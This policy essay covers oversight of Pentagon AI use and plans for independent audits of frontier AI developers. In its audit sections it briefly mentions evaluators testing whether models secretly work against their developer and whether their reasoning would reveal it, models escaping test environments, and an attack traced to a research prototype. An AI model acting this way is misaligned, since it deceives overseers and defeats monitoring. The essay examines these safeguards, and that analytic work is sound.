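The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. A government can have an unlawful motive for one action and enough evidence to support another. But the majority's definition is very broad, since every developer trains its models to refuse some tasks and most can update them. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters for the Pentagon and can update them, which gives it at least as much control as the court found in Anthropic's case. The difference is that OpenAI accepted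 "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic didn't. Under this ruling, a developer that insists on its own limits risks further government action as well as the loss of its contract.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that the country was at war with Iran, and people could die if a model refused a task in the middle of an operation. The appeals court had already said in April that it didn't want to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the military kept using Claude in that war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. That is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent for the department to hear Anthropic's side first.

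### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority has turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also objects that the judges treated the lack of notice and a hearing as harmless, on the grounds that neither would have changed Hegseth's mind.

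*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The court hadn't announced a decision when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* two days later. He thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and courts seldom grant such requests.

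For now the Pentagon still designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the designation doesn't apply to civilian agencies. Business Today reports that on 27 October Anthropic announced a deal giving federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude. On 20 November Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it wasn't doing so for "war activities" or for tasks that Anthropic doesn't allow, but he didn't say whether it had other uses for Claude.

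## Who can check how the military uses the models

When Emil Michael said in November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", people outside the government had no way to check. The table shows what each possible overseer can do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | What it can publish |
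|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of its own service; on a classified network, only what its contract and its staff's clearances allow | Requests that its filters catch; future sales | Its own policies; contract terms that aren't secret |
| Pentagon | Whatever it records | Any use | Anything it decides to declassify |
| Congress | Briefings, reports and evidence it obtains by subpoena | Funding, or a use that it bans by law | Unclassified findings |
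| GAO | Pentagon records and officials' answers | Nothing | Unclassified reports and recommendations |
| Courts | Evidence in the cases that people bring | Unlawful conduct | Rulings, sometimes with redactions |
| Press | Released documents and what sources tell it | Nothing | Most of what it obtains |

Only the Pentagon can both see most of the use and stop it immediately, so it largely supervises itself.

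### What developers see on a classified network

A developer can monitor how customers use a model on its own service, but when the model runs on a classified network, the prompts, answers and logs stay on servers with no connection to the public internet. The developer's engineers can read them only if they have the right clearance, a need to see the material and a contract that gives them access. An engineer who notices something troubling can't describe it to a chief executive or any other colleague who lacks clearance.

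Anthropic was further removed from these networks because it reached them through Palantir. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether its tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept, which cites both reports.

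Amodei's answer suggests that Anthropic had no record it could consult on whether Claude was involved in that strike, although a chief executive who knew classified details wouldn't have been free to reveal them. His answer isn't evidence either way about Claude's involvement. The government's decision to drop its back-door claim in court also suggests that Anthropic had no such record, because without a back door the company couldn't see how the military was using its models.

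OpenAI should be able to see more, because it says it runs its own safety filters and keeps cleared staff involved. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. But a filter screens the text of a request, which usually doesn't reveal the operation behind it. A request to rank a list of buildings by military importance looks the same whether or not an officer will check the answer before anyone fires. The blacked-out oversight section of OpenAI's contract may determine whether the company's staff can follow up on such a request.

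If the military downloads an open-weight model, the developer may see nothing of how the military uses it. Standard open-source licences don't entitle the developer to reports on that use, though a separate contract could.

### The Pentagon's own rules

According to the text of a U.S. Senate bill, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set out in a memo of 26 May 2021 how the Pentagon should put its existing principles for responsible AI into practice, and a plan known as the Pathway followed in June 2022. The memo's six tenets stress oversight across the department, verification and "real-time monitoring". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of the subject, telling NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction". Officials should follow it, but it isn't binding.

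GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. The Senate had called for it in a report accompanying the defence bill for fiscal year 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO chose ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 current AI projects, each from a different part of the department, and surveyed an official involved in each. The projects include tools that identify targets on the battlefield, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

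Most of the officials reported at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Other answers were less reassuring:

- six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment;
- four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets;
- three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

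The first answer isn't necessarily bad, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The third is more worrying, because someone building a tool that picks out targets should know who will notice when it goes wrong. However, an official who doesn't know about monitoring may still be working on a project that another office will watch closely.

Ten answers are too few to represent the whole programme. Even if GAO had drawn the projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%, or roughly 20 to 200 of the 300 projects. Officials were also describing their own work. Neither KJZZ nor ExecutiveGov reports how GAO chose the ten projects or whether any of them uses a frontier developer's model. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage, for example, may not use Claude or ChatGPT. The review is better evidence of how the Pentagon oversees AI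 in general than of how it uses the models in its 2025 contracts.

### Three people for a department

The Pentagon set up the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, and one of its divisions handles responsible AI. GAO found that this division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, a finding that doesn't depend on the sample. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pathway, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

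The division also runs a council where different parts of the department compare their experience. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said this was because the division was busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The council still has no charter that defines roles or sets how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

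GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out, and it didn't answer when NPR asked when it would. But officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was restructuring. The office is now under Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He negotiates with the developers and wants their models in use quickly, and the office's staff, who might slow him down, work for him.

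Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended this emphasis on speed in January, saying that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI", because commanders learn from testing when a system works and when it doesn't. Daniels is more persuasive on most of what GAO examined. Hiring seven people and holding regular meetings would hardly delay the adoption of AI, and a tool that identifies the wrong targets is of little use in a war. Hegseth's argument is stronger when a long test would keep a useful defensive system from soldiers who need it now.

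### What Congress can find out

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* defines oversight broadly, to include Congress's review of a programme both while an agency is carrying it out and afterwards. Congressional committees can hold classified briefings, summon witnesses and refuse to fund a programme. The Pentagon also had to send Congress about 1,400 written reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000.

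The Pentagon now uses AI to help write its reports to Congress. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said he loaded the relevant papers into a model and in five hours got a draft that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. This could be a sensible way to do tedious work, provided somebody checks the draft against the papers. Otherwise, an error by the model could reach the committee that is supposed to oversee the department's use of such models.

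Members of both parties have complained about the Pentagon's governance of AI. At a hearing in May 2025, Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said the department often struggled with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies seemed to have put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, and their committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas.

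### The order on contractors' replies

On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which changes how federal contractors must deal with Congress. Democrats had made government contracts one of their main targets, particularly Pentagon money going to companies linked with Trump's family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). The order applies to tens of thousands of businesses and wasn't written with AI in mind, but it covers every AI developer that sells to the government. That probably includes Anthropic, which still offers Claude to civilian agencies.

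Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) reports that section 2 of the order requires a contractor to "immediately" notify the White House and the contracting agency of any request from Congress about its work or communications with the executive branch, even if the request doesn't seek anything confidential. The contractor must then "abide by any instructions" to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's qualified right to keep certain information confidential. Under section 3, agencies must make contractors comply, and under section 4 they must consider penalties for those that don't, including ending their contracts or barring them from new ones.

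The White House argues that officials will share less information with contractors if they expect Congress to read it, and that this would "stymie the operation of critical Government programs", according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The White House also accuses some congressional leaders of harassing companies. The first argument has some merit for military AI. A developer can't design a realistic test without knowing something about the threats the military faces, and an official might hesitate to describe those threats if a committee could leak them. Presidents of both parties have also used executive privilege against Congress.

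Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, said contractors have "a duty and a right to speak truthfully when Congress calls", as quoted in the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). No court has ruled on the order yet. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* predicts challenges over whether a government purchasing law gives the president this power, and over Congress's right to issue subpoenas and contractors' freedom of speech.

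A narrower objection, based on a federal appeals court ruling cited in Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026), is that the power to claim the privilege belongs to the president "and no one else". The court was upholding the conviction of Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser who went to prison for defying a congressional subpoena. A company that withheld a document because the Pentagon told it to might therefore have no defence if Congress held it in contempt. The present Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute, but prosecutors have five years to bring a charge, which is long enough to reach past the next presidential election.

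If a congressional committee asked OpenAI for the blacked-out section of its contract on oversight, OpenAI would have to tell the White House at once. The signed contract would be hard to present as a confidential discussion because it is a final agreement. The emails negotiating it would be easier to withhold. The advice on AI strategy that the developers agreed to give the Pentagon in their 2025 contracts might be too, because in August the Justice Department issued an opinion extending executive privilege to some communications with "private advisers". Legal scholars have questioned the opinion, including a former Republican head of the office that wrote it.

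Delay may matter more than refusal. The order sets no deadline for the executive branch to review a request, so a company can wait months for instructions while its models remain in use. The order also does not make clear whether it covers requests from GAO, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. GAO could still question Pentagon officials, as it did for its October review, but it might have trouble getting records from a developer.

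For the order to take effect, agencies still have to tell contractors what to do, and the White House budget office has to write guidance. Tillipman points out that whistleblower law protects people from reprisals for reporting misconduct to Congress, but doesn't stop an agency from ending a company's contract because the company answered a committee's questions.

### Courts and journalists

The order covers only requests from Congress, so it doesn't affect the documents that companies must produce in lawsuits. Anthropic's lawsuit has already made Michael's memo public, and The Intercept's has made the 2025 contracts public.

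A court can only rule on a dispute that somebody brings, and someone affected by a military operation would struggle to sue over a model without knowing the military had used it. The government can also ask a judge to keep secret evidence out of a case. Judges can order the Pentagon to stop acting unlawfully, as Judge Rita Lin did in August, though they tend to defer to the military during a war.

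Journalists can publish without waiting for a lawsuit. A newspaper reported that Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets, which the government had not announced. The Intercept reports that on 24 August the New York Times described fully autonomous drones guided by software running on Nvidia chips. Such reports can establish that a technology was used, but seldom how often or with what results, and the Pentagon can decline to confirm them.

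### Exemptions in the disclosure laws

Laws that require developers to publish information about their models do not cover most military use. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. A model that a developer also sells to European businesses still needs a training-data summary and, if it is powerful enough, a risk assessment. European regulators would probably have no right to documents about a version that the developer altered for the Pentagon and supplied to nobody else.

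California's SB 53 has no general exemption for military models, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The word "strictly" should keep this exception narrow. A contract that forbids a company to reveal a particular test result would override the duty to publish a summary of that result, but the company would still need a safety framework. The public can't read the contract, so if a developer omits something and cites a conflict, only the developer and the government know whether one exists.

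A developer's poor view of classified networks weakens these laws further, because it can't report an incident that it never hears about.

### What the Pentagon could disclose safely

The military has good reasons to keep operations secret. An enemy who knew which images a model relies on to find missile launchers could build decoys that fool it. Prompts may contain intercepted messages or details that identify an informant. Even a sudden rise in use by one headquarters could reveal to an enemy that an attack is coming. These reasons apply much less to the rules the military has agreed to follow than to what it is doing with a model at a given time.

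Contract limits on military use would be the easiest information to publish. OpenAI released part of its limits the day after reaching its deal, and an enemy probably could not use them. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is already public. If every developer published its limits, readers could see whether any other clause narrows the phrase "any lawful government purpose" in Google's agreement.

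The Pentagon could state publicly which kinds of test a model must pass before it helps to select targets, who runs them and who can grant an exception. It should keep the results secret, since an enemy could use a list of the model's weaknesses. The text of the standards should also be fixed. The Senate bill that cites the Pathway defines it as the version in effect on 1 January 2025, so later revisions by the Pentagon wouldn't change what the bill refers to.

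The Pentagon could also publish a yearly count of incidents, such as cases where a model identified the wrong target or went beyond its instructions. California already plans to combine and anonymise incident reports in a similar way. An annual total for the whole department would reveal little about any one operation. However, a low number could mean either that the models worked well or that nobody was monitoring them. Three of GAO's ten officials didn't know whether anyone would be doing that monitoring. The Pentagon would therefore also need to publish the number of systems it monitors.

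Inspectors with security clearances could check such figures against the logs. They would see the secret material and publish only a summary, much as an auditor does with a company's confidential records. They shouldn't report to Michael, whose department they would be inspecting. GAO is the most obvious candidate because it works for Congress and already reviews the Pentagon's AI programmes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* examined how the Pentagon and three other agencies buy AI and recommended that they systematically collect lessons from their purchases. All four agreed.

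GAO can't make the Pentagon act on its findings. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2023) reported that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce and recommended that it set a timeline for doing so. Almost three years later, GAO was asking Congress to order the department to set one. Congress could also require the Pentagon to open its logs to GAO for inspection, and could withhold money from programmes that refuse.

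## Independent audits of frontier developers

GAO can inspect the Pentagon's AI programmes because it works for Congress. Most outsiders who examine AI developers are private organisations, and they usually get access because the developer invites them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of these organisations work inside their companies, though whether that counts as an audit depends on the terms.

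### Four kinds of outside assessment

Companies use "independent review" to describe several kinds of work. The table separates them by who chooses what to examine, what outside reviewers can see, what standard they apply and who may publish the result.

| | Who chooses the scope | Access | Standard | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Usually the developer and the evaluator together | Usually one model, through the developer's service | Often just a test score | Often the developer, in its system card |
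| Review of a company's report | The developer, by writing the report | The report and some of the evidence behind it | Whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions | The reviewer, often with redactions |
| Incident investigation | Both sides, for one event | Records of the event, sometimes staff | None fixed in advance | The investigator, often with redactions |
| Audit | The auditor, within an agreed contract | Non-public information about the company and its models | Criteria set in advance | The auditor, or the company with a summary that the auditor endorses |

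Irregular's simulated attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex were a model evaluation, and OpenAI reported the results. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and its work with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack was an incident investigation. Of the cases so far, Schellman's check of IBM against ISO 42001 was the closest to an audit, because it applied a standard IBM didn't write. But that standard covers how a company manages AI in general and doesn't set limits on dangerous capabilities.

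### Auditing a company instead of a model

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is a detailed plan for going further. Its lead author is Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which is developing such audits. Some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if the plan succeeded.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might approve a company's flagship while a riskier model, such as the research prototype behind most of the July attack, runs internally. A finding can also go out of date when the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. And a company can protect its public service well while leaving its weights easy to steal.

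Auditors would look at the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They would check the hardware because a company that can't account for the use of some chips may have used them to train a model it hasn't disclosed. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and the theft of models or data. They would also cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover. The plan is mainly for closed models, since outsiders can already download and test open-weight ones.

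According to the proposal, most outside evaluators in December 2025 still had no more access than ordinary customers. Their assessments were one-off, and developers often updated a system without giving evaluators access to reassess it.

### One claim at four levels of assurance

People often believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. To avoid the same misunderstanding, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

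- **Level 1, limited assurance:** auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **Level 2, moderate assurance:** auditors spend months gathering most of the evidence themselves, but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.
- **Level 3, high assurance:** auditors stay for years, can examine anything and should detect most concealment.
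- **Level 4, very high assurance:** auditors check continuously and could rely on their findings even if a well-funded company were trying hard to cheat.

Suppose a developer claims that it tested a model before internal deployment. The table applies the four levels to that claim.

| Level | Evidence the auditor would need | What could still be wrong | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signed statement, a summary of the tests and interviews with key staff | The company tested a different version, or wrote the summary afterwards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
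| 2 | Samples of dated test logs, the record of the decision to deploy, interviews across several teams and a rerun of some tests | The logs are forged, or staff are using another model that the auditor doesn't know about | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Direct observation of the tests and the decision, plus records of chip use that would reveal undisclosed models | Someone has compromised the monitoring system, or several parties are colluding | Several million dollars a year |
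| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections by separate teams | The company has found a way to cheat that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest practical gain comes from moving from level 1 to level 2. At level 1, an auditor who read a false summary could honestly report finding no problem. At level 2, the auditor would compare the date of the tests with the date staff first got access, and check that the tested model was the one staff were using. The cost is about the same as the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, which is modest for a frontier developer.

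Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. In January they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. With heavy investment, they thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain. They compare level 4 to inspections under arms-control treaties and think it might be needed to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

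Even at level 4, auditors would answer only the question they asked. An auditor would have found the claim true of Claude Mythos Preview, despite the shortcomings of Anthropic's 24-hour review. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors evaluate a company's practices as well as verify its claims. To decide whether 24 hours was enough, an auditor needs a standard for adequate testing.

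### METR at Anthropic

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

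These are better terms than METR had for the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI could remove any non-public information. They followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, according to Reuters. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication.

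METR's access resembles level 2 more than level 3, because level 3 auditors could examine everything, including the architecture. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is alone in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, so a reader who sees a favourable review from one of them can't tell whether Anthropic blocked an unfavourable one. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and is now examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.

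Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has similar access but lacks the inspectors' authority, because Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to let METR stay, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

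OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against it:

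- training did not encourage the models to do this;
- demanding tests do not provoke them into doing it;
- they have not tried it during internal use;
- their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

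The rule about conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that on-call staff had let a test continue after an alarm, as happened on 27 June. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.

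Staff also have to be willing to talk to assessors. In October, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to WSVN's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to*. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an assessor what went wrong.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase doesn't cover other runs, so METR could miss a problem like the July prototype. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit, although it also plans to publish some findings.

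Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because assessors get only the resources each project needs. He is right that this is narrower than an employee's general access. However, OpenAI may be offering more than Anthropic in one respect, because its list of possible resources includes source code, which could reveal the kind of architectural detail that Anthropic withholds from METR.

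### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed in late September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and 308 words long, WSVN reports. The companies agreed to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress.

They also pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", as Anthropic described it. The word "or" makes this a weak promise, because a company could hire a firm to run one test on one model and plausibly claim to have kept its word. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

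### The review framework that the public can't read

The government's unpublished framework for reviewing models is also voluntary. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in Defense One that the framework could influence how companies develop advanced AI (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

Under the framework Trump ordered on 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that officials told companies they would check whether a model could help make biological weapons, break into classified systems or disrupt the networks that control nuclear weapons. The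 review exempted open models, which one executive said could be just as dangerous.

The companies at the White House meeting on 4 August saw a draft of the AI model evaluation framework. They included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the secrecy could give some companies a head start.

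The administration's defenders cite national security and say the framework is still changing. A columnist at Semafor argued that the government wasn't hiding much, because it hadn't yet worked out how to do the reviews. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there may be good reasons to classify the test itself, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is sensible. Publishing the test questions could help a developer train its model to pass, or show an attacker what to try, but neither risk comes from disclosing who runs the review, how long it takes and what happens after a failure.

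The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security, so developers have reason to cooperate. The reviewers may also face political pressure. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at a Commerce Department centre for AI safety, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

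The table compares the main voluntary schemes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | White House accord | Federal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI | Left to each company | Hacking, biological and nuclear security |
| Access | Similar to a risk assessor's, with exceptions | Selected models, data, records and staff | No terms reported | The model, for up to 30 days |
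| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company | The government |
| Who pays | Probably METR | No terms reported | No terms reported | The government |
| Publication | METR, with narrow redactions | Apollo, with redactions and limits on staff interviews | No terms reported | Framework secret |
| Enforcement | None by law | None by law | None | None by law |
| Progress | Work began by 15 October | Agreement signed on 16 November | Anthropic and OpenAI have appointed evaluators | Draft shown to companies in August |

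### Audits in state law

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, so developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite auditors. But more than a year will pass before the first audit, and developers could release several generations of models before then. The audits will also be no stricter than a company's own framework if auditors check only whether the company followed it.

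As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer could have used it as a defence if sued over an injury. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register in which AI auditors would enrol and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Neither proposal would have required every frontier developer to undergo an audit.

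The legal defence in SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that if a company gets broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit, almost everyone else is worse off than with no scheme at all.

In November 2026, California officials proposed having licensed evaluators check every covered developer, but the Legislature would first have to approve the plan.

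### Auditors who depend on the companies

An auditor that expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to detect their frauds, as warnings about relying on a few large clients. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because it has so few developers. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each one.

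Anthropic will directly pay one of its evaluators, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could also damage the companies' joint group.

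Nonprofits that use their own funding avoid this conflict, and Anthropic has discussed this arrangement with some of them. But they still depend on the developer for access, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may not get access again. METR's right to publish without approval doesn't guarantee that it will be invited back.

Paying auditors from a common fund and having someone other than the developer assign them would deal with both problems. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay auditors at levels 3 and 4, and urge progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. Extending the ban to the whole team might be impractical, because many of the experts used to work for these companies and can't easily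 sell their shares.

### Too few people, too much access

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Six people can't cover everything, but they can answer a narrow question well. Two people could establish when a model was tested and when staff first used it. Readers may take a finding about one question as approval of the whole company, so an audit report should list what the team didn't examine.

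Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who have many of the necessary technical skills, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology. Software could also flag changes to a model automatically. These measures will not produce hundreds of experienced auditors by 2028, so Illinois may have to choose between making audits less thorough and delaying them.

More auditors also mean more people who could leak or steal secrets. Other industries manage this risk with restricted rooms, monitored laptops and penalties for leaks, and METR's staff already use Anthropic's hardware. Auditors can also run tests inside a sealed part of a chip, where they can't copy the model and the developer can't see the test questions. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't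 in public use.

Security is a good reason to control how auditors see sensitive information, but seldom a reason to deny them all access to it. If a company denies access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count this against it, as financial auditors do.

### Who should write the standard

Gallagher argues that an audit proves little if the standard is hollow, and gives Anthropic's compliance framework as an example. This objection would apply even to a well-funded auditor with full access, who could accurately report that the company had kept every promise even if those promises required almost nothing.

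American financial auditing divides the work among several organizations. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, writes the accounting rules under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator. Companies prepare their accounts under those rules, and auditors check the accounts. Since the Enron scandal, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the auditors. In frontier AI, a developer typically writes its own safety rules, chooses who checks them and negotiates what the checkers may publish.

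*Frontier AI Auditing* answers half of this problem well. It proposes a body like the Oversight Board that would license auditors, repeat some of their work and revoke the licences of bad ones. Several governments could appoint its board, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. But this body would govern how auditors work, not what safety rules developers must follow. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a specific way to set those rules, and acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive ones.

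The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market" to fill that gap. As Gallagher summarises it, the government would define the outcomes it wants, and would license and oversee competing private bodies that develop the technical methods for achieving them. For example, the government might require that a model give a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. One licensed body might test this with laboratory trials and another with expert interviews, and each could change its methods as models improved.

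Licensing private bodies to approve models would suit a field in which tests quickly become obsolete. But these bodies might compete by being lenient, because developers would prefer the one that approved models fastest. The government would have to detect this and withdraw the lenient body's licence. It could detect leniency about common failures by comparing results, such as how often models approved by each body escaped their test environments. But a body with poor methods might go for years without a rare catastrophe, so the government would also need enough expertise to inspect the methods themselves, which the private bodies were supposed to supply.

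Accounting's rules and inspectors took decades to develop, and auditors still miss frauds. Accounting also measures money, whereas there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will deceive its developer. A standard for auditing frontier developers would have to start with what people can already check. The state could set a minimum period for outside testing before internal use and guarantee auditors access to unreleased models. An expert body could write and regularly update the tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers should advise on the rules and the tests because they know the models best, but they shouldn't have the final vote on either.
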